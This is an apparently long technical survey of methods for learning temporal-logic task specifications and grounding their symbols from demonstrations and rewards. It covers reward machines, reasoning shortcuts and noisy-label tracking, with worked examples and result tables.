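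The method tried three candidate formulas, taking about half an hour for each. The first two allowed the arm to grasp the cup before pressing the button, and the first also allowed it to tilt the cup on the way to the customer. Both permitted lower-cost movements than the demonstrations. The third was the true formula. It left out the distractors, even though both demonstrations passed through the hand-over region, because that visit added nothing to the cost.

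The regions hardly changed; only the boxes for the cup and the customer shrank a little, because smaller boxes made the imperfect demonstrations look closer to optimal. This reflects the demonstrators' inefficiency, not new information about the cup. The experiment mostly tests whether the method can find a formula from good region estimates.

In the third experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The learner had to find the formula, all four regions and the weights in the cost function. Its only prior information was that the regions are boxes and that p₄, the building, stands on the ground. From one demonstration, it returned a formula that requires visiting p₂, p₃ and p₄ and avoiding p₁. This formula swaps the symbols for the building and one of the regions to visit, because a single flight didn't show which of the four boxes reaches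 the ground.

If the learner has swapped the boxes as well as the symbols, the error is harmless at this site but, as with the earlier exchange of lava and water, not at a new site with correct labels. Two or more demonstrations corrected the swap, and with all four the method recovered the formula, the regions and the cost weights exactly, in 44 minutes. The names of the three regions to visit are still interchangeable, which is harmless unless a later task treats the regions differently. Chou and colleagues note that labels, for instance from a sensor that detects whether the robot has grasped an object, would remove the ambiguity.

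The quadrotor then planned flights between new starting points and goals around the same building. The learned propositions are boxes in that building's coordinates, so a different building would need new ones.

### No vocabulary at all

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) object that the approach of Chou and colleagues requires complete knowledge of the dynamics. Their own method instead assumes that important states come up often. It clusters similar states from the demonstrations, treats each cluster as a sub-goal, and builds an automaton that records the orders in which people completed the sub-goals.

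In a test on a physical robot arm that builds two stacks of two blocks, the method found four sub-goals and six acceptable orders from nine demonstrations. When the camera couldn't detect the yellow block, the robot switched to another acceptable order. In a simulated drone task modelled on the quadrotor experiment, the method also found the three places to visit, and a separate path planner planned the flights between them.

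Dropping the dynamics limits what the method can learn. Good demonstrations avoid the lava, so lava forms no cluster, and the learner can't discover "never touch lava". A doorway that everyone passes through could become a sub-goal even if the task doesn't require it, whereas a learner that considers costs can ignore it. The designer must also choose which groups of features may define a sub-goal, such as the coordinates of each block. The same team's *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) learns reward machines from visual demonstrations, again without predefined propositions.

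*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, which Ozay co-authored, infers labels from changes in behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator reaches the same plain tile twice, then goes to the charger the first time and to a drying tile the second. Since its position is the same, it must be remembering something, and the two histories must lead to different states of the reward machine. If the only difference between the histories is that one includes a blue tile where the other includes a plain one, those two tiles need different labels. A solver searches for a labelling function and a machine that satisfy all such requirements.

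This method requires no predefined regions, rewards or event detectors, but it requires the dynamics and an upper limit on the size of the machine. It also requires data on how the demonstrator acts after every history up to a certain length, equal to the number of environment states times the square of the machine-size limit. For six tiles and a limit of three machine states, this means histories of up to 54 steps. An active version reduces the data required by querying particular continuations.

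The solution is unique only up to machines that produce the same behaviour under the dynamics in question. Two such machines could lead to different behaviour if a wind started to blow, and the original demonstrations wouldn't show which is right.

### Predicates learned from what actions change

Unlike a box of coordinates or a list of labelled tiles, a predicate such as "the robot is holding x" can in principle apply to a new object, if one learned classifier serves every object that can stand for x. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) learn such classifiers from demonstrations without labels for the predicates they invent.

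Their method, IVNTR, relies on how actions switch predicates on and off. Suppose a robot can pick up a toy, put it down and push a box. For "holding", the pattern of effects is +1, −1 and 0, because picking up makes it true, putting down makes it false, and pushing leaves it unchanged. For each guessed pattern, the method trains a neural network to find a property of the states that changes in that way. If no such property exists, the network's error stays high and the search moves to another pattern. With ten actions there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible patterns, so the method uses the errors to choose which to try next. It finally selects the predicates that help a planner reproduce the demonstrations with little searching.

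The patterns in the demonstrations don't always determine what a predicate means. If every grasp succeeds, "holding the toy" and "the gripper is closed" are true at the same times, so a classifier could learn either. If the robot later closes its gripper and misses the toy, only the second is true.

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by having a language model propose the patterns. Its system, UniPred, learned three to four times faster than IVNTR in the domains both could solve. On camera images, its classifiers start from features that a pretrained vision model extracts, and 20 demonstrations per task were enough.

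Both teams tested their predicates on tasks with more objects than the demonstrations contained. The first three rows below are results from simulation, and the last two are results for plans made from real images.

| Task | What is new in the test | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites (Li and colleagues) | Three satellites and three targets, up from two of each | 99.2% | 93.2% |
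| Engraving blocks (Li and colleagues) | Five or six blocks, up from three or four | 98.4% | 79.2% |
| Climbing and transport (Li and colleagues) | Two platforms, up from none or one | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Table cleaning (Wang and colleagues) | More toys and new starting positions | 94% | 92% |
| Retrieval from clutter (Wang and colleagues) | Three targets, up from two, and more obstacles | 94% | 98% |

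IVNTR averaged 77% on new tasks across its six simulated domains, while the learned policies it was compared with stayed below 35%. In the climbing and transport task, even an expert-designed planner reached only 82%. IVNTR also controlled a four-legged robot in two climbing tasks, scoring 0.78 and 0.55, against 0.83 and 0.59 for an expert's planner. These results are good evidence that learned predicates can work with new arrangements of familiar kinds of object. They provide little evidence about new dynamics, because the robots had the same actions in training and testing, and both methods assume a known, deterministic model of what those actions do.

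Wang and colleagues also tested two classifiers, "in the box" and "hand empty", on 100 real images each, with new objects and backgrounds. Classifiers trained on the original 20 demonstrations did poorly, especially on "hand empty". After the team enlarged the training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images, accuracy rose to 97% for "in the box" and 88% for "hand empty". If a plan depends on five independent readings of "hand empty", 88% accuracy gives a 53% chance that all five are right. The robot rechecks its predicates after every action, so it can recover from some errors, but most of UniPred's remaining failures on the physical robot came from misread predicates in unfamiliar states.

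These predicates also serve a different purpose from the ones in "never touch lava". They describe how to do the task, and both methods still require the designer to supply the predicates that define the goal. In the transport task, for example, the designer supplies "the target is in the container", and IVNTR invents predicates for the steps that lead there.

The invented predicates also don't have to match human concepts. In a block-stacking task, success on new tasks fell from 82.0% to 62.8% when Li and colleagues replaced the patterns IVNTR had found with ones from an expert's planner. So the invented predicates were better for planning, but a safety engineer would find it hard to check a formula written in symbols such as "P2_1".

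The vocabulary also depends on what the robot can do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their predicates depends on the controllers they started with. A robot that can't tilt a cup has no action that makes "spilled" true, so its demonstrations contain no effects from which to learn that predicate. Like the portable symbols of James and colleagues, these propositions come from a particular agent's interaction with its surroundings.

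### What has replaced the 2020 method

Later methods improve on parts of Chou and colleagues' method, but none described here replaces all of it. The reward-machine method doesn't need the shape of each region specified, but it works only with a finite list of states. The neural methods replace boxes with classifiers that can handle images and new objects, but they take the goal as given and offer nothing like the conservativeness theorem. An engineer who needs to know which parts of a map are certainly free of lava may still prefer Chou and colleagues' method, if the dynamics and the demonstrator's cost function are well enough understood.

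Much recent research avoids the problem by keeping the vocabulary fixed. According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), most methods assume either that the formula is known or that its propositions are observable. That paper drops both assumptions by learning from rewards, as a later section discusses. Fahim and colleagues (2026) still start from label traces, and *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) also starts from a fixed vocabulary and labelled demonstrations. Ten propositions give 10,000 possible four-step sequences, too many to demonstrate one by one. The labels let the robot learn the individual behaviours and combine them when someone asks for a new sequence.

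## Can a formula teach an agent what its own symbols mean?

Engineers often know the task but lack only a labeller. They can write "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door, in any order" as a formula, but an agent that receives only images can't tell which of them show a pickaxe. A pass/fail verdict on each attempt gives it some evidence. If an attempt passed, all three things must appear in its images, and if it failed, at least one must be missing. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses this idea to learn the labeller from the engineer's formula and the environment's rewards. Researchers call the problem semi-supervised symbol grounding, because the supervision applies to the formula's result and never to an individual symbol.

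### How a neural reward machine learns

The labeller is a neural network that takes one image and assigns a probability to each symbol in a fixed list. The symbols are mutually exclusive, and one of them stands for an empty cell, so the probabilities add up to 1.

These probabilities go into an automaton for the task. An ordinary automaton reads a definite label and moves to a definite state. Here the label is uncertain, so the machine keeps a probability for each of its states. Write p_t(i) for the probability of symbol i at step t, q_t for the row of state probabilities after that step, and Mᵢ for the table of moves that symbol i causes, with 1 for each move and 0 elsewhere. Then

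q_t = Σᵢ p_t(i) · q_{t−1}Mᵢ

Each state has a reward, so the state probabilities give a probability for each possible reward. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the machine assigned to the reward the agent received.

In the earlier example, "avoid lava until charged", the reward is 1 in *charged*, −1 in *failed* and 0 in *waiting*. The agent crosses a plain tile and then reaches a charger, but the half-trained labeller gives uncertain labels to both images.

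| Image | Plain | Charger | Lava | *Waiting* afterwards | *Charged* afterwards | *Failed* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tile | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Charger | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The true rewards are 0 and then 1, so the loss is −ln 0.80 − ln 0.66, or 0.64. A standard training algorithm can calculate how the loss depends on each label probability and adjust the network. Raising the probability of "charger" for the second image lowers the loss. Moving probability from "lava" to "plain" for the first image also lowers it. If 0.1 moves, the final probability of *charged* rises from 0.66 to 0.73. A reward can therefore correct the label of an earlier image.

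The agent learns to act while the labeller is being trained. Umili and colleagues add the machine's state probabilities to the agent's observations, and retrain the labeller every 120 episodes on the recorded states and rewards. The labeller starts with random weights, so the agent's record of its progress is unreliable at first and improves as the labels improve.

The labeller learns little from rare rewards. The automaton for the three visits has eight states, one for each set of things already visited. If only completing the task earns a reward, unsuccessful attempts give the labeller no useful feedback, and a successful one shows only that the last image was a pickaxe, lava or a door. Umili and colleagues therefore use potential-based shaping, which also makes learned rewards ambiguous, to make the reward depend on how many visits remain, so the eight states share four reward values.

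The simulator can reward the agent for each new visit only because it stores what every cell contains. Outside a simulator, a person or device would have to recognise lava well enough to issue the rewards during training. With this method, people don't have to label every image, but the rewards still depend on the true labels.

Umili and colleagues tested eight formulas in a grid modelled on the video game Minecraft. The agent saw its coordinates in one version and a 64-by-64-pixel image in the other. With a neural reward machine, it earned almost as much reward as an agent given the true labels, especially when it saw coordinates. A recurrent neural network that received the rewards but no formula did much worse and often stopped improving early. This is good evidence that a formula helps an agent learn its task even when nobody has grounded the symbols, but weaker evidence that the agent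 learned what the symbols mean, because an agent can also earn the full reward with the wrong labels. Pannacci and colleagues also point out that in a grid with a fixed layout, learning a symbol is as trivial as recognising one image.

### Counting the wrong meanings that fit

Suppose the network labels lava as "pickaxe" and the pickaxe as "lava". After any sequence of moves, the swapped labels still give the correct number of remaining visits. Every predicted reward is correct, and the loss is as low as it would be with the right labels.

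A reasoning shortcut is a map from symbols to symbols that agrees with all the data but changes at least one symbol. A symbol is ungroundable through a formula if some map sends it to a different symbol and the renamed formula is logically equivalent to the original, in which case more data can't determine what the symbol means.

The Minecraft grid has five symbols: pickaxe, lava, door, gem and empty cell. Each can take any of the five names, and two can share a name, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 maps. Two short attempts are enough to find the ones that preserve "visit pickaxe, lava and door in any order":

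- The attempt *pickaxe, lava, door* passes, so its renamed version must pass too. The three new names must therefore be "pickaxe", "lava" and "door" in some order, which allows six arrangements.
- The attempt *pickaxe, lava, gem* fails. If the gem had the same new name as the door, the renamed attempt would pass. The same argument rules out the new names of the pickaxe and the lava, so the gem must become "gem" or "empty". So must the empty cell, which makes four combinations.

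Every map that meets these conditions preserves the task, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 such maps, including the identity, which leaves every symbol unchanged.

Suppose the task fixes the order as pickaxe, lava, door. The renamed version of the successful attempt must contain those three names in that order, so only one of the six arrangements is possible. The gem and the empty cell still have four combinations, so four maps remain. All five symbols are ungroundable through the any-order formula, but only "gem" and "empty" are ungroundable through the ordered one.

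Umili and colleagues counted the maps for each of their eight tasks, where a, b, c and d are different symbols.

| Task | Maps that preserve it, including the identity |
|---|---|
| Visit a and b in any order | 54 |
| Visit a, b and c in any order | 24 |
| Visit a, then b | 27 |
| Visit a, then b, and c at any time | 4 |
| Visit a and b in any order, never c | 8 |
| Visit a and b in any order, never c or d | 8 |
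| Visit a, then b, never c | 4 |
| Visit a, then b, never c or d | 4 |

The average is 27.3 for the four tasks without a prohibition and 6 for the four with one. Umili and colleagues consider these numbers low compared with 3,125 and conclude that the tasks are suitable for grounding. That conclusion seems too generous if anyone plans to reuse the labels. The rewards don't favor the correct map over the others that fit, so the target should be 1.

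Checking every map for logical equivalence took about seven minutes per formula, but Umili and colleagues found a method that takes less than a second on average. It starts with all the maps and all attempts that are one symbol long. If an attempt and its renamed version produce different rewards, it discards the map, since lengthening the attempt can't repair the mismatch. It then adds a symbol to the remaining attempts and tests again. The search skips an extension if both versions have reached states that the automaton can never leave, or if the new symbol wouldn't change either version's state. When nothing is left to extend, the surviving maps preserve the task for attempts of any length. In the ordered task, swapping pickaxe and lava fails in the first round because visiting the pickaxe counts as progress and visiting the lava doesn't.

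These counts assume that the agent sees every possible sequence, which a real environment may not allow. If a wall keeps the agent away from the gem, the gem can take any of the five names, and the any-order task has 60 maps instead of 24. In an environment without the wall, the labeller might then output "door" for the gem and end the task early. The counts also assume that all images of the same thing get the same label, whereas a network could label some empty cells "empty" and others "gem".

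### When the task changes

Suppose the agent has learned to visit the pickaxe, lava and door, and an engineer reuses its labeller for the task "reach the pickaxe and never touch lava". If the labeller has swapped the symbols for pickaxe and lava, the agent walks into the lava and stays away from the pickaxe, while its automaton records a success. Of the 24 maps that fit the first task, 16 mislabel the real lava. The swapped regions in the quadrotor task had the same cause.

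*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in driving. A car learns from dashcam images and the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its network can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop correctly every time, even if the training data contain every combination of the two. There are four kinds of scene, depending on which of the two are present, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign each kind one of the four descriptions. A scene with neither must keep its own description, but each of the other three can take any of the three descriptions that require stopping, so 3³ = 27 of the 256 assignments always produce the correct action.

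Marconato and colleagues then imagine the same network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency. The ambulance drives on when there are pedestrians in the road. Formal verification doesn't catch the mistake if it relies on the same network, because a proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians covers only what the network labels as a pedestrian.

High accuracy on the original task can't rule this out. One check that needs no labels is to train several networks separately and compare their symbols. If they all predict the rewards correctly but apply the lava symbol to different images, the task has shortcuts. Agreement is less informative, because all the networks may have learned the same wrong mapping from images to symbols.

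### What the remedies cost

According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the formula, the variety of the training data, the loss and the range of maps the network can represent. Each remedy changes at least one of these factors. Some of these remedies would have the following effects on the any-order lava task.

| Remedy | Maps left of the 24 | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
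| Label examples of all five symbols | 1, if the network generalises from them | People have to label images |
| Also train on "never lava" | 8 | Needs rewards or verdicts for another task |
| Require labels from which a second network can redraw the image | 12 | Prevents merged symbols but not swaps |
| Encourage the network to use all symbols equally often | No guaranteed reduction | Cheap, but swaps remain |
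| Fix the order of the visits | 4 | Changes the task |

The most obvious remedy is to label the symbols directly, but this can require a lot of labelling. In scenes with many objects, a flexible network may learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. Another method uses a few labelled examples of each symbol as prototypes and classifies new images by how similar they are to these prototypes. It can reduce the shortcuts as much as full labelling does, provided that the network represents images of the same symbol similarly.

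Other remedies avoid labelling but offer weaker protection. Abductive learning uses the formula to work out which labels could explain a verdict, then trains the network on the most plausible ones, which may be wrong. Smoothing stops the network from becoming certain of any label, including a wrong one, but the network can still divide its probability between several labels that give the same verdict.

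According to Marconato and colleagues' summary of results on standard benchmarks, several of the remedies prevented all shortcuts in arithmetic with images of handwritten digits. On BDD-OIA, a driving benchmark, none of the four remedies tested, including direct labelling, prevented all shortcuts.

Training on several tasks can help a great deal, but the choice of tasks matters. In one example, a network receives images of a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. These sums allow 60 readings of the four digits. If the network must also predict whether the left digit is larger, 15 readings remain. If it must predict the product instead, four remain, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues recommend the product and state that it and the sum together leave only the correct reading, but this is wrong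 for these two pairs. Only the sum, product and comparison together leave a single reading.

### Ten thousand formulas and one labeller

Adding tasks can also remove all the shortcuts in the Minecraft grid. The task "visit pickaxe, lava and door in any order" allows 24 maps. Adding "never lava" cuts them to 8, then adding "pickaxe, then door" cuts them to 4, and adding "eventually gem" leaves only the identity map.

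Pannacci and colleagues use this effect on a large scale by training one agent on 10,000 formulas. Each formula has its own automaton, but all share a single labeller, so a swap that fits one task will usually produce wrong rewards in another. This lets them do without shaping. The agent receives 1 when it completes the task, −1 when it makes completion impossible, and 0 otherwise. They train the labeller on episodes that ended in 1 or −1, and on those where the labels implied that the task was over when it wasn't.

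The two test environments are a seven-by-seven Minecraft-like grid and FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured circles. The objects move to random places in every episode, so the labeller can't memorise their positions. Some tasks require one or more sequences of visits, while others also forbid one symbol until the task is complete. The test formulas are new, and some are longer than any in training.

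Pannacci and colleagues compare their agent with one that has the true labels and with a 2020 method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu. That method trains a small recurrent network for each proposition and operator, then connects them in the shape of the formula. It needs no known labels and produces no explicit ones. The scores below are average total rewards. An agent can't violate the tasks without a forbidden symbol, so for those tasks the scores are success rates.

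| Environment and task | Learned labels | True labels | Kuo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, visits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, longer sequences of visits | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, visits with a forbidden symbol | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, longer sequences with a forbidden symbol | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| FlatWorld, visits | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld, two sequences instead of one | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
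| FlatWorld, visits with a forbidden symbol | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |
| FlatWorld, longer sequences with a forbidden symbol | −0.207 | −0.175 | −0.250 |

In the grid, the labeller becomes accurate within a million frames, only about 5% of the training run. It learns faster when the tasks include a forbidden symbol, probably because violations produce more rewards to learn from. In FlatWorld, every method fails on the avoidance tasks, including the one with true labels. The labeller still exceeds 95% accuracy there, so the agent's main difficulty must be learning to act.

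The results are strong evidence that a varied set of formulas can ground five symbols from rewards alone. The labeller also works on new layouts, which a list of coordinates could not, but the icons, colours and dynamics never changed. If a new environment drew lava with a different icon, the formula wouldn't help the labeller recognise it until the agent had collected new rewards there, probably including some from stepping in the lava.

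### One verdict for a whole sequence

Some recent work studies grounding without an acting agent. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) gives a network sequences of images, each with a single label for whether it satisfies a known formula. The method evaluates the formula directly, without an automaton, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

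The method used to combine degrees of truth has a large effect on learning. Suppose three images are "not lava" to the degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Gödel logic gives "never lava" the lowest of these values, 0.7, so training corrects only the third image. Product logic multiplies them to get 0.504, and training corrects all three. Łukasiewicz logic adds them and subtracts 2, which gives 0.4. For 20 images, it subtracts 19 from the sum and replaces a negative result with 0. If each of the 20 has a degree of 0.9, the result is 0 and training corrects none of them.

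The experiments used images of handwritten digits and clothing. With eight classes of image, the three logics produced these average results:

| Logic | Images labelled correctly | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Łukasiewicz | 37.6% | 87.7% |
| Gödel | 19.9% | 86.2% |

With Gödel logic, the network mislabels four out of five images but still predicts 86% of the verdicts correctly. Random guessing would label 12.5% of the images correctly if the classes were equally common. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the poor labels to weak corrections during training, which leave the network stuck in a bad solution that small steps can't improve. Symmetry between the symbols is unlikely to be the main cause, because the network learns most of the labels from the same formulas with product logic. So a network can predict most verdicts correctly while mislabelling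 most images, even when the formula contains enough information to correct the labels.

Product logic also compares well with methods that use automata. On sequences of 200 images with eight classes, it labels 95.6% of the images correctly, compared with 92.2% and 95.0% for two automaton methods. Its logic calculations take 1.6 seconds per pass through the training data, and theirs take 23.8 and 32.6 seconds. On simpler problems, the three are about equally accurate. T-ILR, a 2025 method from the same group that uses Gödel logic, performs much worse than all three.

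The speed could matter for removing shortcuts, because that takes many formulas. Pannacci and colleagues built the automata for their 10,000 formulas in advance because building them during training would have taken too long. They suggest fuzzy logic as a way to avoid automata.

### If the formula is unknown too

A neural reward machine can also learn its automaton by adjusting its transition tables during training. In the method Umili and colleagues describe, the tables start with probabilities for every possible move, and a "temperature" setting gradually pushes each row towards a single next state. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* presents a method for learning the labeller and the automaton together from rewards.

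The symbols then have no fixed names. Applying any permutation of the symbols to both the labeller and the automaton leaves every predicted reward the same, as in the earlier exchange of lava and water. Five symbols have 120 permutations, and no task or amount of data can rule any of them out. Before giving the automaton a new labeller, an engineer would have to look at images and work out which symbol stands for lava.

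## What happens when an agent acts on imperfect labels?

Even with the right formula and a well-trained labeller, a robot will sometimes misread its surroundings. A wrong label can make it lose track of how much of the task it has done. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) analyses what an agent in this position should do and tests what it learns to do.

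In this framework, the true labelling function L determines the rewards, but the agent never sees its output. The agent can consult an abstraction model, which is any existing estimator of features that matter for the task, such as a labeller. The agent receives the true rewards while it trains, so the true labels must be available somewhere in the training environment. After training, the agent has only its observations and the abstraction model.

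Li and colleagues prove that this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. Here the full state consists of the environment's state and the reward machine's state, and the latter is hidden because it depends on the true labels. Any learning method for partially observable problems therefore applies in principle.

They also prove that replacing the abstraction model leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. The model computes its estimates from observations and actions the agent already has, so it adds no information. A good model can still make learning much faster.

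Another theorem compares this agent with one that sees the true label after every step. If the observations reveal the full state of the environment, seeing the labels doesn't change the optimal behaviour, because the agent could work them out from its own history. Otherwise, the labels can matter. In the paper's example, a coin toss puts the agent in one of two states that look identical, and it stays there. One button earns 1 in the first state and the other earns 1 in the second. A single proposition is true in only one of the states. Over ten steps, the agent earns 5 on average without labels, because it has to guess, and 9.5 with them, because it knows the state after its first step.

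The result for fully observed environments holds for one fixed L. An agent can learn from true rewards which tiles count as lava on one map, and then act perfectly there even with a useless labeller. On a new map that knowledge no longer applies, so the quality of the labeller matters again.

### Digging twice in the same cell

In the 2024 paper's running example, a robot in a mine has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells at the right edge contain gold, and two others contain worthless pyrite. The robot knows its position but can't tell gold from pyrite. Its abstraction model gives each cell a probability of containing gold, which is 0.3 for one pyrite cell and 0.6 for the other.

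The simplest way to track progress is to round each probability to yes or no and feed the result to the reward machine. The pyrite cell at 0.6 then counts as gold. The trained robot typically digs there, goes straight to the depot and earns nothing.

Keeping the probabilities seems safer, but the probability of having found gold rises with each dig in the same cell if the robot treats the results as independent. After one dig in the cell with a 0.3 probability of gold, the machine is in the state "has gold" with probability 0.3. After a second dig, the probability of having found gold at least once is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7^k.

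| Digs in the same cell | Tracked probability of having gold | Correct probability given the robot's information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The mistake is to ignore the correlation ρ between the results of two digs. If each dig has probability p of producing gold, the probability that at least one of them does is 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p), which is 0.51 − 0.21ρ when p = 0.3. Unrelated digs have ρ = 0, so the probability is 0.51. Two digs in the same cell either both produce gold or both fail, so ρ = 1 and the probability is 0.30, the same as for one dig.

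A labeller is usually a fixed function, so it makes the same mistake each time it receives the same input. In a small grid, the robot can allow for this by counting only its first dig in each cell. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't scale to worlds with infinitely many states, where the labels of similar states may be linked in arbitrary ways. The sunlit tile from an earlier section is an example, because a camera may never record exactly the same image of it twice.

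Digging in a different cell can provide new evidence. If the robot digs once in the cell at 0.3 and once in the cell at 0.6, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72, provided the labeller's errors about the two cells are unrelated. A robot that counted only the first dig in each cell learned to dig in several cells before going to the depot, whereas the robot that treated every dig as independent kept digging in the same place.

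The agent earned no extra reward by doing so, since the rewards in training depend on the true labels. But it estimates future reward by averaging over the machine's states, weighted by the tracked probabilities. The estimate is higher for states in which it has gold, so each useless dig raises the average by raising the tracked probability of those states.

In an earlier version of the work, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) gradually increased the labeller's errors in a similar mine. Rounding worked well with small errors but failed as soon as one pushed a cell across the 0.5 threshold. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in one cell. Counting only first digs was much more robust.

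### Three ways to track the machine's state

The 2024 paper compares three methods, named Naive, Independent Belief Updating and Temporal Dependency Modelling. The table uses plainer names for them. A method is consistent if, with the best possible abstraction model, it gives the correct probability of each machine state after every history.

| Method | What the model predicts | Consistent if the agent sees the full state | Consistent otherwise | Model reusable for a new formula |
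|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | One label set for each step | Yes | No | Yes, with the same vocabulary |
| Independent updating | A probability for each possible label set | Yes | No | Yes, with the same vocabulary |
| Direct prediction | A probability for each state of the machine, from the whole history | Yes | Yes | No |

All three are consistent in fully observed environments because a perfect model is possible there. The neural reward machines of Umili and colleagues use a method similar to independent updating, according to Li and colleagues, so they may share its weakness.

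The automaton for "avoid lava until charged" shows how the simpler methods go wrong. Suppose a robot in the dark crosses a tile that is lava with probability 0.5. Hard labels must place the automaton in either *waiting* or *failed*, which loses the uncertainty. Independent updating assigns 0.5 to each. Then a lamp comes on, and the robot sees that the tile was plain. The probability of *failed* should drop to 0, but no transition leads out of *failed*, so independent updating leaves it at 0.5 or above. Direct prediction recalculates the probabilities from the whole history and can return 0.

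### Reversing through a red light

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the mine and in three harder simulated environments. In Traffic Light, an agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. It has a forward-facing camera and can reverse. If it crosses on red, it receives a penalty, but only when it gets home. In Kitchen, a cleaning robot has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already at the start, and the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and drives into a portal. There are 18 possible colours, and touching a wrong pillar carries a penalty of 0.2.

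The team recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each of these three environments to train the abstraction models, giving between 103,000 steps (Traffic Light) and 3.7 million (Colour Matching). Each step was labelled with the true propositions and the true state of the reward machine, and every method used the same data. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the models also kept training on the agent's own experience, so unfamiliar data can't explain the failures there.

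The two baselines were an agent that saw the true labels and an agent that had a recurrent network as memory but no reward machine. Over eight runs, the agent using direct prediction learned about as fast as the agent with true labels and reached similar rewards in every environment. The agent with only memory made little progress in any of them. The results of the other two methods depended on the environment.

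| Environment | Hard labels | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Wanders outside the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Completes the task | Completes the task | Completes the task |

A reversing car's camera doesn't show the traffic light. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so the most probable label for every reverse crossing is "not red". Even if 40% of those crossings were on red, the machine would never record a violation. The agent learned to reverse through the junction because it was faster. More training data can't correct the labels, because the camera doesn't capture the light when the car reverses.

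Independent updating makes the same error in Kitchen as in the mine. After t steps outside the kitchen, it puts the probability that each chore is done at 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps, the tracked probability that all three are done is 0.95, so the robot has little reason to open the door. The correct probability is 1/27, or about 0.04.

Hard labels worked in Kitchen partly by luck. A probability of 1/3 rounds to "not done", so the robot goes in and looks. If the residents did each chore in advance 60% of the time, the same rule would mark all three as done while the robot was still outside.

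An agent can sometimes compensate for a poor tracker. In Colour Matching, the labels are least certain when the car is only just close enough to count as touching a pillar, and the trained agents avoided this uncertainty by driving closer. On recordings of random driving, only direct prediction tracked the machine's state accurately. A high score in training is therefore weak evidence that the tracker would work with a different policy.

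### What direct prediction gives up

Direct prediction did best, but its model predicts the states of only one reward machine. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some transitions may be too rare for the model to learn, which could lead to poor outcomes in deployment. In the 2022 version, they note that a labeller can in principle be reused in new tasks and environments as long as the propositions keep their meaning. An engineer who chooses direct prediction gives up much of that advantage, which was one of the reasons for writing a formula.

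The loss is smaller if only the formula changes. If the engineer has kept the training episodes with their true label traces, running the new automaton over those traces gives its true state at every step, so nobody has to label anything again. The model still needs retraining, and the old episodes must contain the events the new formula refers to. For example, episodes of random driving that never reached the package would not help with a task that begins with delivering it.

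A new environment is harder, because the correct probability of a machine state depends on the dynamics, such as how often the residents wash their own dishes in Kitchen or how long the light stays red in Traffic Light. A model that has learned the light's timing in one town will misjudge a reverse crossing in another, even if the formula, the camera and the meaning of "red" are all the same. So the component that tracks progress through the formula can depend on dynamics that the formula leaves out. A labeller that infers things it can't observe has the same problem, whichever method uses its output.

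### Using measured error rates

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) looks for a compromise. Its filter doesn't need true machine states for training, but it does need each proposition's rates of correct and false detection, which the team measures on labelled trajectories. It also needs a prior giving the probability of each label set in each state of the machine. The prior can include physical facts, such as that anything with a shape also has a colour. The reward machine can include physical preconditions, such as that the agent must unlock a drawer before opening it.

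In their example, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to reach something red. Six of the 64 cells contain an object, two of which are red, and every object is either a circle or a triangle. The labeller detects a true proposition 90% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. Suppose it reports "red" but no shape. With hard labels, the machine would record success. But because red objects are rare, the probability of success is only 0.37 before accounting for the missing shape. The missing shape lowers it to 0.06, because a real red object would probably have produced a shape reading too. If the labeller reports both "red" and "circle", the probability is 0.84.

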